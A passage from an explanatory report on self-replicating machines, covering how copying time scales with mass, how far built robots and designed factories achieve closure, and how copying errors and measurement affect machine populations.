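The furnace row assumes that the insulation gets thinner in proportion to everything else. A smaller furnace therefore loses more heat per kilogram of contents, because it has more surface per kilogram and a thinner wall. For the same reason, simply shrinking the aluminium cell would be impractical. It would have more electrode area per kilogram, but its salt would be hard to keep molten.

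Motors scale down badly because their force comes from current in their windings, and thinner windings carry less. Small motors are easier to cool, so they can take somewhat more current for their size, but they must still be larger relative to the machine they drive.

Labour costs are a likely reason that industry does not already use tiny machines. A machinist can tend only a few machines at once, so it pays to make each one big. Robots that work for almost nothing would weaken this reason for building big machines, but not the reasons that involve heat.

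### Carl Feynman's small machine shop

Carl Feynman used this scaling in his five-week estimate, which he contrasted with Binder's. He started with an ordinary machine shop weighing 6,250 kilograms. He calculated the labour that had gone into its machines from their weight and price, counting everything beyond the cost of steel as wages. The result was about a year of one machinist's time, and a professional machinist he asked agreed with this figure.

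He then replaced the machinist with a robot. A robot can work four times as many hours a week, but he assumed it would take twice as long over each job, so the copying time fell from a year to about 25 weeks. Shrinking the shop fivefold cut this to five weeks. The result would be a metal shed a metre across that weighs 50 kilograms and takes in a 60-kilogram package of castings, electronics and other parts for each copy.

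Starting from one of each, after a year there would be about 1,000 small shops, totaling 50 tonnes, and four large ones, totaling 25 tonnes. After two years the small shops would total 50,000 tonnes and the large ones 100 tonnes. Feynman would keep the shops copying themselves at the smallest size for as long as possible, then have them build larger shops in stages, up to full size. He stopped at a fivefold reduction because going further would require watchmakers' methods.

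Each shop would draw 3 kilowatts, which comes to about 50 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of new shop. On Binder's figures, 75 square metres of solar film weighing only 7.5 kilograms could supply this power on average, so powering the shop itself is not the difficulty.

Precision is a bigger problem. If two parts of a normal machine must fit to within a hundredth of a millimetre, the same parts at one-fifth scale must fit to within two thousandths of a millimetre. The shed also has to hold robot arms, cameras and electronics, which shrinking a lathe does not provide.

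Several readers doubted that such a shop could run by itself. One had worked for a company that spent more than a decade trying to automate its machining completely. Its machining cells often ran unattended for six hours or more, but people still had to step in. The fourfold gain from continuous work depends on robots handling those interventions too.

Another reader objected to the materials. Feynman had replaced carbide cutting tools with hardened steel ones, because the shop could make and resharpen those itself, and had avoided most plastics. The reader pointed out that specialists had already rejected such substitutes as less efficient. Feynman answered that he was trying to shorten the copying time, not to minimise cost. But the switch to hardened steel also adds time, because carbide tools can cut steel several times faster. Giving them up could cancel much of the gain from shrinking,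 at least for the hours spent cutting.

The most damaging objection is that machine tools may not be what limits an economy's growth. In Binder's tables, with robots working round the clock, the machine-tool industry could double its capacity with about 29 days of its own output, even with ordinary-sized tools and including those its suppliers need. Solar power with today's panels would need 19 months. Tiny workshops would give such an economy machine tools far sooner than it could use them. The steel mill also can't shrink to match the workshops. Feynman guessed that the smallest sensible mill would melt a cubic metre at a time and supply 15,000 of his sheds.

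### Whether copying time follows a law of mass

Feynman's scaling rests on how machines work. Freitas and Merkle took a broader approach and plotted copying time against mass for 126 species and nine artificial systems, built or proposed. They drew this line through the points, with the time t in seconds and the mass M in kilograms:

t = 1.78 × 10⁷ × M^(1/4)

A one-kilogram replicator should therefore take about 200 days to copy itself. The next table compares the line with three machines from the plot and several other cases. The auxons are small solar-powered machines that the physicists Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt proposed.

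| System | Mass | Time on the line | Measured or projected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* | 10⁻¹⁵ kg | 53 minutes | 21 minutes |
| Fruit fly | 1 milligram | 6.5 days | 1–4 days |
| Human | 60 kg | 1.6 years | 18 years |
| Auxon | 20 kg | 1.2 years | 4.6 months |
| Carl Feynman's small shop | 50 kg | 1.5 years | 5 weeks |
| NASA's lunar factory | 100 tonnes | 10 years | 1 year |
| Freitas's self-copying space probe | 443 tonnes | 15 years | 54 years |

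Freitas and Merkle write that the auxon, the lunar factory and the probe all lie close to the line, and they do on a chart that covers nearly 20 powers of ten in mass. The lunar factory is still ten times faster than the line and the probe nearly four times slower, and both are unbuilt designs. A tenfold error is too large to tell whether industry could double in a month or a year.

The species data have a further problem, because they mix several kinds of time. Freitas and Merkle used division time for bacteria, time to first flowering for trees, and gestation for mammals and birds. Human gestation takes nine months, less than the line predicts, but that excludes the time a child takes to grow up. For viruses they used the time to the first new copy, but viruses rely on the ribosomes of the cells they infect. Krupovic and Koonin suggest that supplying their own ribosomes would take viruses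 too much time and energy.

A better test of the biology comes from Lynch, Trickovic and Kempes (2022), in *Evolutionary scaling of maximum growth rate with organism size*, who compiled the fastest growth rates of 934 kinds of organism and adjusted them to 20 °C. They measured how fast an individual adds mass at its fastest stage of life, so their rates are not population doubling times, but they do use one definition throughout. No single law fits:

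| Group | How maximum growth rate changes with mass |
|---|---|
| Bacteria that feed on organic matter | Rises, as M^0.29 |
| Single-celled eukaryotes that feed on organic matter | Falls, as M^−0.21 |
| Invertebrates | Falls, as M^−0.18 |
| Organisms that live on light | Falls, as M^−0.07 |

Under the quarter-power law, an organism a million times heavier than another grows 32 times more slowly. The factor is 12 with the exponent for invertebrates and less than three with the exponent for photosynthetic organisms. Growth rates still vary about tenfold among organisms of the same mass.

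The usual physical explanations, such as the limits of surface area or of branching blood vessels, predict a steeper fall than this. Lynch and colleagues propose that much of the slowdown is genetic. Large organisms have small populations, so a mutation that slightly slows growth can spread by chance before natural selection removes it, and many such mutations accumulate over time. The evidence is indirect, but if the proposal is right, part of the trend comes from genetic flaws that an engineer would have no reason to copy.

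Machines may not follow the quarter-power law. In Hall's analysis of factories that use convergent assembly, reported by Freitas and Merkle, adding a stage twice as large makes the factory eight times heavier but only quadruples its output, so it takes twice as long to make its own mass. Copying time therefore rises with the cube root of mass. Feynman's estimate uses the same scaling, with copying time falling from 25 weeks to five for a shop five times smaller and so 125 times lighter. Under the quarter-power law, it would have fallen only to seven and a half weeks. Hall found that a factory whose stages changed shape as they grew could match the quarter-power law, but nobody knows whether real machinery could have those shapes.

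Neither rule can give a doubling time for a whole industry, because both apply to the mass of a single replicator. A tonne of bacteria doubles as fast as a gram of them if food, space and oxygen are plentiful. In industry, the replicator is the smallest collection of mines, mills and factories that can make everything it contains, and nobody knows how much that weighs. If it weighed a billion tonnes, the Freitas and Merkle line would give a copying time of more than 500 years, whereas Binder's tables put the doubling time of an automated economy at about one year.

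## How much of themselves machines have been able to copy

Nobody has yet built a set of machines that can make all of its own parts. Since the 1950s, engineers have built devices that do part of the work of copying themselves, while people and suppliers do the rest. The fastest takes two and a half minutes per copy, about a quarter of the time the fastest bacterium takes to double. Whether such a time is relevant to industry depends on how much of the copy the machine itself made.

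### Machines in a store of parts

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann imagined a machine surrounded by a "sea" of spare parts. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes how it would work. The machine picks up parts one at a time, checks each against the instructions on a memory tape, throws back the wrong ones, and joins the rest together. When the new machine's body is complete, the original copies its own tape onto the blank one inside and switches the new machine on.

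Von Neumann's machine assembles copies of itself entirely from parts it does not make. He wanted to know whether self-copying was logically possible, so he did not need to specify how long it would take. He also saw that the problem becomes trivial if the parts are complicated enough. The NASA team illustrated this with a robot that reproduces by inserting a fuse into another robot that is otherwise complete.

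The geneticist Lionel Penrose built something much simpler in the 1950s. When he shook a tray of loose plywood blocks with hooked edges, they slid about without joining. When he added a pair already hooked together, it tilted neighbouring blocks so that they hooked together in the same way. The blocks could hook together in two ways, and each kind of pair produced more of its own kind. The pairs therefore copied a single choice between two arrangements, and the shaking supplied the energy.

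Robots with motors followed. *Self-reproducing machines* (Zykov, Mytilinaios and Adams, 2005) describes robots made of identical cubes that can build copies of themselves. According to *Researchers build a robot that can reproduce* (2005), a Cornell University account, each cube is about 10 centimetres wide and can swivel along a diagonal, so a stack of four can bend like an arm. Electromagnets hold the cubes together. The stack bends over, sets its top cube on the table, then fetches more cubes from feeding points and piles them on that cube. It cannot reach over a stack as tall as itself, so the new robot helps to finish its own construction.

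The blog post *Robotics* (2005) quotes a caption from the original article, according to which the whole process took about 2.5 minutes. People only had to refill the feeding points. If every copy had immediately started building another, one robot would have become nearly 17 million within an hour, and the experimenters would have had to supply about 67 million cubes, each with its own motor, magnets and computer.

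### Four ways to measure closure

The NASA study's three questions about parts cover only one kind of closure, and the study also considers closure of energy and information. A system has energy closure if it can generate enough power, in the right form, to build a copy of itself. It has information closure if it can control all the work without outside help. The system may still take in sunlight and rock, as long as it gathers them itself.

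Closure of parts can be measured by number or by mass, and the two figures can differ widely. In the NASA study, the usual measure is the mass of outside supplies divided by the mass of everything the copy needs, so a factory that imports 5 kilograms in every 100 has 95% closure by mass. But the imports would probably be microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are small and numerous, so the factory's closure by number of parts could be much lower.

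The cube robot scores very differently on different measures:

| Measure | What the cube robot supplies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly | It puts all four cubes of the copy in place | 100% |
| Parts, by number | It makes no cubes | 0% |
| Parts, by mass | It makes no material | 0% |
| Energy | It draws power from contacts in the table | 0% |
| Control | It runs its program without a human operator | 100% |
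| Copying the program | Every new cube arrives with the program inside | 0% |

Information takes up two rows because running a program is different from copying it. Von Neumann's machine does both, but the cube robot can skip the copying because its feedstock already contains the instructions.

### Printers and machine shops

RepRap printers make some of their own parts from plastic. Their developers have put the share at about half, not counting nuts and bolts. Excluding fasteners can raise the figure a great deal. For example, if a printer has 100 printed parts, 100 bought ones and 300 screws, the printed share is half when the screws are excluded but only a fifth when they are counted. Suppliers provide the motors, steel rods and electronics, a wall socket provides the power, and a person assembles the printer. RepRap's estimate of a week per doubling for its standard printer depends on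 all of this help.

In a 1980 report reprinted by Freitas and Merkle, NASA consultant William Bradley asked whether a metalworking machine shop with skilled operators could copy itself. His test was whether the shop could make every part of every machine in it, and any temporary equipment the work required. He concluded that it could, and hobbyists have since shown that simple tools are enough to build a lathe, a drill press or a milling machine.

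Bradley then proposed replacing the operators with mobile robots that the shop would build. Closure failed at this step because the shop could make most of each robot but not its computer chips or memory. It would also need outside supplies of power, abrasives, heating equipment for its furnace, and steel rods, strips and plates. Bradley gave no copying time, but Freitas and Merkle think a typical modern machine shop might take a few months to a year to copy itself.

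### NASA's lunar factory

The design in the NASA study starts from soil, which is much harder. A 100-tonne "seed" factory would land on the Moon, and robots would spend a year unpacking it, paving a platform and putting up solar panels. Mining robots would then collect soil, a chemical plant would separate it into elements, and other machines would turn these into parts and assemble them. The factory would use about 1.7 megawatts and make its own mass in equipment each year.

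The one-year copying time is a planning assumption. The team could not yet specify the factory's mass or power needs, and its estimates total 63 to 146 tonnes and 0.5 to 11.5 megawatts. The team also assumed that only the original seed would need a year of unpacking and paving. If every later factory also needed a year of preparation, the number of working factories would double about every 17 months instead of every 12.

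Full closure was possible in principle, the team concluded, but it might be cheaper to make 90–95% of the mass on the Moon and import the rest. The reason is that some elements are very rare in lunar soil. For each element:

soil needed per kilogram of product = element's share of the product / (its share of the soil × fraction recovered)

If copper makes up 1% of a machine, each kilogram of machine takes about 750 kilograms of lunar soil, because the soil contains 14.4 parts per million of copper and the study assumes that a plant can recover 93% of it. Aluminium makes up 6.8% of the soil, so 0.16 kilograms of soil would be enough if aluminium could do the same job at the same weight.

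The scarcest element determines how much soil the factory has to process:

| Product | Soil per kilogram for full closure |
|---|---|
| NASA's factory design, with 18 elements | 45 kg |
| Typical non-fuel materials, with 28 elements | 1,631 kg |
| US industrial materials, with 84 elements | 2,984 kg |
| Human body | 107,527 kg |

The three industrial mixes reach 90% closure with only 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product. Nearly all the digging is for the remaining 10%. The human body does worst because lunar soil contains very little carbon, hydrogen and some other elements that people need. The Cornell account makes the same point with rabbits, which reproduce well in a forest but not in a desert or in space.

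The more soil a plant must process per kilogram of product, the longer it takes to supply material for a copy of the factory. In its *1980 Solar Power Satellite Program Review* (1980), the Space Studies Institute describes a smaller, 37-tonne lunar installation that would copy its main machinery in 90 days. Its 6-tonne chemical plant could process 40 times its own mass in a year. If each kilogram of product required 2 kilograms of soil, the plant would take less than four months to process enough for another 37 tonnes. If it required 45 kilograms, the plant would take about seven years. A bigger plant would process the soil faster, but the factory would then have to copy the bigger plant.

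The 90-day figure seems incomplete, because in that time the plant would produce only 23 tonnes of aluminium, iron and silicon, and the installation weighs 37 tonnes. Either the copy omits some equipment or the remaining material comes from elsewhere.

Closing gaps in the parts list raises a similar problem, because a machine that makes a missing part has parts of its own. If making each part adds an average of one or more new parts to the list, the list never ends. If the average is 0.5, the list grows to twice its original length, and if it is 0.9, to ten times. The NASA team argued that the list must be finite for some set of machines, since human-run industry already makes all its own machines, but did not know how small that set could be.

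*Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017) proposes starting with simple equipment that people on Earth control remotely and that can make only part of itself, so full closure isn't needed at the start. Each generation would make a larger share of the next. Over about 20 years, 12 tonnes of equipment from Earth would grow into at least 156 tonnes of industry, and perhaps as much as 40,000. If all 12 tonnes arrived at the beginning, the mass would double on average every five and a half years in the slow case and every 20 months in the fast one.

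### Robots that assemble robots

Experimenters have had more success when they start with finished modules. In *Self-Reconfigurable Robots for Collaborative Discrete Lattice Assembly*, Smith, Abdel-Rahman and Gershenfeld of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology describe a robot they built that can assemble another from eight modules (two grippers, two wrists and four elbows). The robot stacks the modules, and small heaters melt the solder that joins them. A person hands it each module and connects power to the new robot once the first module is in place.

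Each soldered joint takes about six minutes to melt and cool. Eight modules in a row have seven joints, so the soldering alone takes about 42 minutes if the robot makes them one at a time. Smith and colleagues also had a robot walk back and forth on the building blocks, and 7.1% of its steps failed. At that rate, it has a slightly less than even chance of taking ten steps without failing.

In 2022, Gershenfeld told MIT News that a fully autonomous system of this kind was still years away. *Hierarchical Discrete Lattice Assembly* (2025) presents a newer robot that walks over the structure it is building, but robots that assemble other robots remain a future goal.

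Living cells can serve as modules too. In *AI-designed Xenobots reveal entirely new form of biological self-replication*, Brown describes clumps of frog cells, called xenobots, that researchers assembled by hand. The clumps swim around a dish and push hundreds of loose cells into piles, which become new xenobots a few days later. Solar Daily reports that one of the offspring made a pile that matured into a second generation. But the xenobots only gathered cells that were already alive, with their own genes and stored energy. This is much less than a frog does when it makes new cells.

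*Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024) describes robots built at Columbia University from magnetic bars that crawl by getting longer and shorter. Each bar weighs 280 grams and has its own battery. Six bars joined into a pyramid, which moved at least 66% faster down a slope after it picked up a seventh bar as a walking stick. The pyramid could also help other bars form another pyramid. People controlled the robots from a keyboard, and the flat arrangement of bars needed a ledge to crawl off and an obstacle to lean on before it could fold into a pyramid.

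The newest demonstration, from October 2026, comes closer to reproduction. In *Robotic Budding*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made a three-module robot and a five-module robot from one type of module, which contains two motors, a battery and a small computer. An operator steered each robot from one loose module to the next until it had collected enough for a copy. The collected modules then folded into shape, broke away from the parent and moved independently.

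Each design did this once. Zhang and colleagues give no copying time and have not yet tested whether the offspring can make another robot. Their work extends the cube experiment because the modules were lying loose and one type of module could form two different bodies. It is also a step back, because it needed an operator and the cube robot did not. The two experiments were 21 years apart, and in both, people supplied every motor and chip ready-made.

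### Factories that use their own robots

Commercial factories now make humanoid robots in large numbers, and some use their own robots as workers. In September 2026, the Chinese company UBTECH opened a plant that can make one every ten minutes, according to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026). In what UBTECH calls "robots making robots", its humanoids work alongside human staff, unloading and stacking goods, loading equipment and carrying materials.

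These jobs do not include making robot parts. *Weltweit erste intelligente Fabrik für humanoide Roboter nimmt die Produktion auf* (2026) lists the final assembly equipment as robot arms, power-assisted lifting devices, driverless vehicles and rotating workbenches. Going by these accounts, humanoids help to move other humanoids through the factory, but the share of a humanoid that they make is close to zero.

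The plant's rate of one humanoid every ten minutes is also not a copying time. If 50 of the company's humanoids worked in the plant, it could produce another 50 in a little over eight hours, but it would not have made another building, another set of robot arms or any of the suppliers' factories.

The same caution applies to UBTECH's competitors. XPeng, a Chinese carmaker, told Xinhua that its new humanoid line has automated more than 80% of its core manufacturing processes. That figure counts work done by any machine, so it doesn't show how much the humanoids do. XPeng's robots will first greet customers, guide visitors, carry out inspections and handle small items. Faisal (2026) reports in *XPeng's IRON Humanoid Is Heading to the Factory Floor* that mass production will begin in January 2027 and that the line should eventually finish a robot every two and a half minutes.

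The American company Figure has gone further in bringing production in-house. It announced in *BotQ* a production line for up to 12,000 humanoids a year, and has since reached a rate of one an hour. According to The Robot Report, Figure concentrates on assembling the robots' actuators, hands and batteries itself, but it still depends on outside suppliers for parts (heise online, *Figure AI builds BotQ factory for mass production of humanoid robots*). Figure told Xataka On that its humanoids would join the production line and that their number would grow substantially, but it has not published what share of the work they do.

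### Why closure usually costs time

The machines that copy fastest leave the most work to others:

| System | What it starts from | Built? | Time to copy or double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube robot | Finished cubes | Yes | 2.5 minutes |
| MIT robot | Finished modules | Yes, with human help | At least 42 minutes |
| RepRap printer | Plastic, motors and electronics | Yes, with human help | About a week |
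| Carl Feynman's small shop | Castings and electronics | No | 5 weeks |
| Space Studies Institute plant | Lunar soil | No | 90 days |
| NASA's lunar factory | Lunar soil and a few imports | No | 1 year |

Freitas and Merkle noticed the same pattern when they plotted copying time against mass. A simple robot that assembles copies of itself from Lego components was far faster than their trend line predicted for its mass. They note that copying time also depends on how many parts a machine has, how much it must make from raw material and how much of its control it can leave to outside equipment.

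When a machine copies itself from bought parts, the supplier still needs time to make them. Once the cube robots had used up the existing cubes, they could multiply only as fast as the factories that make the cubes.

The Robot Report says that some parts on Figure's production line used to take over a week on a computer-controlled cutting machine and now take less than 20 seconds in a steel mould, which is at least 30,000 times faster. But the moulds are expensive and take time to make. A factory that makes a million parts from one mould can almost ignore both. An industry that doubles every week would need twice as many moulds every week, so the time it takes to make them would matter again.

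### How organisms compare

Viruses are the clearest example of fast replication through low closure. A virus brings its own instructions but relies on the infected cell for ribosomes, energy and raw materials. T4, a virus that infects *E. coli*, can make a hundred copies of itself in about half an hour, equivalent to a doubling every four and a half minutes. Bare *E. coli* ribosomes would take slightly longer, five minutes, to double because they would have to copy themselves, while the virus does not have to copy any ribosomes.

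| Organism | What it takes in | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| T4 virus | A living cell | About 4.5 minutes |
| *E. coli* in broth | Amino acids and other finished ingredients | 21 minutes |
| *E. coli* on glucose | Sugar and salts | 55 minutes |
| *Chlorella ohadii* | Carbon dioxide, water, salts and light | 1.5–2.5 hours |
| *Mycoplasma pneumoniae* | Most of its ingredients, from human tissue | About 7 hours |

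*Mycoplasma pneumoniae*, in the last row, breaks the pattern. It is a parasite that gets most of its building blocks from its host, yet it doubles more slowly than an alga that makes everything from simple chemicals. A replicator with low closure has less to make, but it can still replicate slowly. The parasite's doubling time of seven hours is an estimate based on the speed of its ribosomes.

Closure seems to slow machines much more than it slows organisms. The alga takes about four to seven times as long to double as *E. coli* in broth, while the planned copying time of NASA's factory is about 200,000 times that of the cube robot. The comparison is not quite fair, because even a bacterium in broth makes all its own proteins, whereas the cube robot makes none of its parts. But cells also have an advantage over industry, because the same ribosomes can make the extra enzymes a cell needs for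 another chemical process, from the same 20 amino acids. A factory that needs another process may have to add a furnace, a press or a chip plant, each of which comes from a different kind of factory.

### Assembly times are not doubling times

None of the robots described here has a measured doubling time, because measuring one would require several generations of copies that make their own copies. The xenobots reached a second generation. No one has yet tested whether the offspring in the October 2026 experiment can copy themselves. RepRap printers have gone through many generations, but people assembled every printer.

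In the experiments, robots joined finished parts in minutes, so assembly is unlikely to keep an automated industry from doubling in months or weeks. The experiments provide very little evidence about how fast machines could make the parts. The only copying times for machines that start from rock or soil are design estimates of months to a year, made before anyone had built the equipment. Human-run industry is still the only system that makes its own steel, motors and chips, so its capital and output remain the best evidence for how long it takes to make them.

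## Whether copying errors slow or stop a machine population

A machine population that doubles 30 times grows a billionfold. Some of its machines are then 30 copies removed from the original, so a small fault added in each round could leave them barely able to work. Bacteria also make copying errors, yet their lines of descent have lasted billions of years.

### How cells copy their DNA

Bacterial DNA is a string of several million letters, and a cell copies it in three steps. First, the copying enzyme selects the letter that pairs with the one on the old strand. Second, it checks each letter it adds and cuts out most of the wrong ones (proofreading). Third, mismatch repair proteins replace letters that do not pair properly.

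In *The mutational landscape of Bacillus subtilis conditional hypermutators*, Tanneur, Dervyn and colleagues (2025) measured what these steps contribute in a common soil bacterium. They disabled proofreading, mismatch repair or both. About every 26 generations they restarted each culture from a single colony, which gave natural selection little chance to remove mutants. Then they sequenced the DNA and counted the changed letters.

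| Steps at work | Errors per letter copied | Errors per genome copied | Copies without an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 3.3 in 10 billion | 0.0013 | 99.9% |
| No mismatch repair | 1.7 in 100 million | 0.07 | 93% |
| No proofreading | 5.5 in 100 million | 0.2 | 80% |
| Selection only | 5.7 in 10 million | 2.3 | 10% |

(The first row comes from earlier experiments on a closely related strain. The last two columns assume a genome of 4 million letters.)

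Mismatch repair removed about 98% of the errors that reached it when proofreading worked, but about 90% when proofreading did not. Tanneur and colleagues think the extra errors partly overwhelmed the repair proteins. A surge of faulty parts could overwhelm a factory's inspectors in a similar way.

Even the bacteria that made more than two errors per copy grew about as well as normal ones in short tests, so most single-letter changes evidently do little immediate harm. Over a longer period, all four lines of this strain evolved lower error rates, one of them about 50 times lower.

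### Why longer instructions need more accurate copying

In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how accurate copying has to be. Suppose that a set of instructions has N letters, that each letter has a chance μ of being copied wrongly, and that any error produces an inferior version. The chance of a perfect copy is:

(1 − μ)^N ≈ e^(−μN)

If the original makes W times as many copies as the inferior versions do, it can hold its place among them only if W × e^(−μN) is greater than 1. Taking logarithms gives Eigen's error threshold:

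μ × N < ln(W)

If W is 2.7, its natural logarithm is about 1, so the instructions can survive only if copying introduces less than one error per copy on average. *Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes* points out that an error rate of 1% per letter therefore limits the instructions to about 100 letters.

*E. coli* has 4.6 million letters, so with the same advantage its error rate has to be below one in 4.6 million. Tanneur and colleagues cite a rate of about one in a million for its copying enzyme without proofreading or repair. At that rate, each copy would have an average of 4.6 errors, and only one copy in 100 would be perfect. With proofreading and repair also working, *E. coli* makes about one mistake in 1,000 generations, according to *The Symmetrical Wave Pattern of Base-Pair Substitution Rates*.

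Error rates in nature fit this pattern. RNA viruses, which have short genomes, make one error per 10,000 to one million letters, while bacteria make one per billion to 10 billion (*Viruses in astrobiology*). Microbes with DNA make roughly 0.003–0.004 errors per genome, whatever its length, which *Fidelity in Archaeal Information Processing* calls Drake's rule.

According to *Rigorous mathematical analysis of the quasispecies model*, the formula applies only when all the faulty versions are equally bad. If each further error does the same proportional damage instead, *Adaptation in simple and complex fitness landscapes* shows that there is no threshold, and some perfect copies persist at any error rate.

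Crossing the threshold does not have to kill a population either. Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005), in *Quasispecies Made Simple*, explain that the best version can disappear because a slower-breeding but sturdier version replaces it. A population dies out only when even its best members leave too few sound copies:

copies made in a lifetime × share without a fatal error < 1

This second condition matters more for machines, because their owners can decide which version to build. If a machine made 20 copies before it wore out and 18 of them had fatal faults, its line would still grow.

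### Why cells can tolerate faulty proteins

Cells make proteins far less accurately than they copy DNA. In *Translation accuracy in E. coli*, Stikeleather, Ali and colleagues (2026) found about 1.8 wrong amino acids per 1,000 across the bacterium's proteins. The working copies of genes that ribosomes read contain far fewer errors, one in 100,000 to one in a million, according to *deTELpy*. Most protein errors therefore arise at the ribosome or when the cell attaches an amino acid to the wrong carrier.

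*Protein aggregation as a bistable switch in bacterial cell fate* cites an estimate that 20–23% of new proteins contain at least one wrong amino acid. Larger structures are more likely to contain errors. At Stikeleather's rate, the proteins in a ribosome, which total about 7,500 amino acids, contain 13 or 14 errors on average, and fewer than one ribosome in 700,000 has no errors.

Ribosomes also make the proteins for new ribosomes, so a bad one could produce worse ones. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, recounts that biologists worried about this in the 1960s and 1970s. A simple version of their models is:

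error in the copy = new error + c × error in the parent

where c is the share of the parent's error that affects the copy. If c is less than 1, the error settles at the new error divided by (1 − c). If c is 1 or more, it keeps growing until nothing works. Living cells normally stay on the safe side of this limit.

### Keeping the plan separate from the builder

Cells keep c low partly by building every ribosome from instructions in DNA rather than copying one protein from another, so a mistake in one ribosome does not change the instructions for the next. Von Neumann described the same arrangement for machines in 1948.

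*The General and Logical Theory of Automata* (von Neumann, 1951) describes a self-replicating machine in which one part builds the new body from a stored description and a separate part copies the description without interpreting it. Because it works from a description, such a machine can, in principle, build a copy in better condition than itself. A machine that copied itself by measuring its own parts would also copy their scratches and wear.

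Faults in the description pass to later generations. Von Neumann expected most of them to be lethal, but he noted that a machine that also makes another product can still reproduce if the fault is in the plan for that product. All its descendants then make the altered product. A factory that also makes pumps could therefore multiply for many generations while producing defective pumps.

The effect of a fault also depends on its type. In the replicator designed in *Mechanical Self-replication* (2024), changing one bit of the instructions should matter little, but adding or deleting one has profound effects.

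Digital storage can prevent nearly all copying errors. The charge in a computer's memory leaks, so the computer has to rewrite every bit thousands of times a second. Even so, the rate of undetected and uncorrected errors worldwide is negligible, according to *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011).

A file can also carry a checksum, a short number calculated from its contents. If the receiving machine calculates a different number, it discards the file and fetches another copy. A random error has about one chance in 4 billion of getting past a 32-bit checksum, and longer checksums make the chance far smaller. The new machine can fetch its plans from a central archive instead of from its parent. Copying a terabyte of plans at a gigabyte a second takes about 17 minutes.

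### How measurement stops tolerances from drifting

A part can have defects even if the file it is made from has none. *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* (2026) notes that physical errors need different remedies from file errors: feedback control, quality testing and metrology (the science of measurement).

Tools can pass on their errors. In a screw-cutting lathe, for example, a guide screw moves the cutting tool along the workpiece, so any unevenness in the guide's thread appears in the new one. Battison's *Screw-Thread Cutting by the Master-Screw Method since 1480* traces the history of this method. Suppose that cutting each screw adds an error of 2 thousandths of a millimetre, and that each new screw guides the cutting of the next. The table applies the ribosome formula, with errors in thousandths of a millimetre.

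| Share of parent's error passed on | After 1 copy | After 5 copies | After 30 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Half | 2 | 3.9 | 4 |
| All | 2 | 10 | 60 |
| 110% | 2 | 12 | 329 |

If the machine needs parts accurate to 10 micrometres and each copy inherits all of its parent's error, the total error reaches that limit in five generations, assuming every error goes in the same direction. Random errors would partly cancel, and the typical total after 30 generations would be about 11 micrometres.

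Engineers learned long ago to make copies better than the originals. *Maudslay's Methods Of Originating Screws* describes turning the guide screw end for end, using different parts of it, and linking two guide screws so that the tool followed their average. If two screws have independent errors of similar size, their average has a typical error about 30% smaller.

A worker can make flat surfaces without an accurate original. If the worker scrapes two metal plates until they match, one may be slightly domed and the other slightly hollow. Quality Magazine explains that finishing three plates against one another prevents this. If plates A and C both fit plate B, they must have the same shape, and two plates of the same shape can fit each other in every position only if they are flat.

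Modern metrology goes further by using a natural standard of length, the wavelength of light. NIST's *Three Dimensional Metrology* describes a measuring machine whose lead screw was among the most accurate in the world. Engineers added laser interferometers to measure distance against this standard and kept the screw only to move the machine. They also measured the machine's errors at points 5 centimetres apart throughout its working space. If a machine always goes 12 thousandths of a millimetre too far at some point, its controller can subtract that amount.

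The wavelength of a stabilised laser does not depend on how many generations of machines came before it. A new machine calibrated against it inherits almost none of its parent's error in length, so c is close to zero. The lasers and sensors may be hard for a small replicator to make, but a large industry needs relatively few of the best ones because each can calibrate many working gauges.

### Wear and contamination

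Calibration cannot repair worn parts. *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (Marinko, 2026) warns that materials deteriorate and that the systems meant to repair them age too. The paper concerns spacecraft that would travel for tens of thousands of years, whereas engineers have almost no experience with machines that last more than about 50 years.

Wear matters much less in a fast-growing industry because most of the stock is new, as with Binder's solar film, and so is the repair equipment. If machines failed at random after an average of one year, a doubling time of 30 days would rise only to 34 days.

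Contamination can accumulate when old machines are recycled into new ones. Copper from wiring, for example, is hard to remove from scrap steel. But a machine stock that doubles must get at least half its metal from new sources. If each round of recycling adds 0.05% copper and half the metal is new and copper-free, the copper content levels off at 0.1%.

### How much failed copies slow growth

If each machine makes one copy per cycle and inspectors scrap half the copies, the stock grows by half each cycle instead of doubling. Doubling then takes ln(2)/ln(1.5), or about 1.71, cycles instead of one. If new capacity starts work piece by piece throughout the cycle, halving the useful output halves the growth rate, so doubling takes twice as long.

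| Copies that pass inspection | Doubling time, one copy per cycle | Doubling time, continuous growth |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.01 times as long | 1.01 times as long |
| 90% | 1.08 times | 1.11 times |
| 50% | 1.71 times | 2 times |
| 10% | 7.3 times | 10 times |

Faults that escape inspection and pass to later copies need a different calculation. If every generation carries a 1% chance of a fatal flaw, about 74% of lineages (0.99³⁰) would still be sound after 30 generations. About 790 million of a possible 1.07 billion machines would work. If the flawed machines stopped at once and the others continued, the doubling time would increase by only about 1.5%.

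Even 74% is too low if old machines keep working. After 30 rounds in which every machine makes one copy, the average machine is only 15 copies removed from the original, and about 86% are sound. An industry starting from today's capital would also need fewer rounds. Forethought estimates that world energy use could grow 1,000 to 10,000 times, which would allow 10 to 13 doublings.

Gradual decline is more serious than rare fatal flaws. Kowald illustrates this with a model of self-copying space probes, in which performance S falls by 5% per generation and copying stops when it reaches 10%:

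time to make a copy = k / (S − 0.1)

The constant k sets the overall speed. Copying takes twice as long by the 13th generation as in the first and more than seven times as long by the 30th, and it has stopped by the 45th. Kowald acknowledges that the breakdown follows from the assumption that performance always falls, so the model shows what uncorrected drift would do, not how likely it is. His probes are light-years apart, whereas factory owners on Earth would notice the slowdown and could bring in new gauges or tools.

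### Testing parts instead of whole machines

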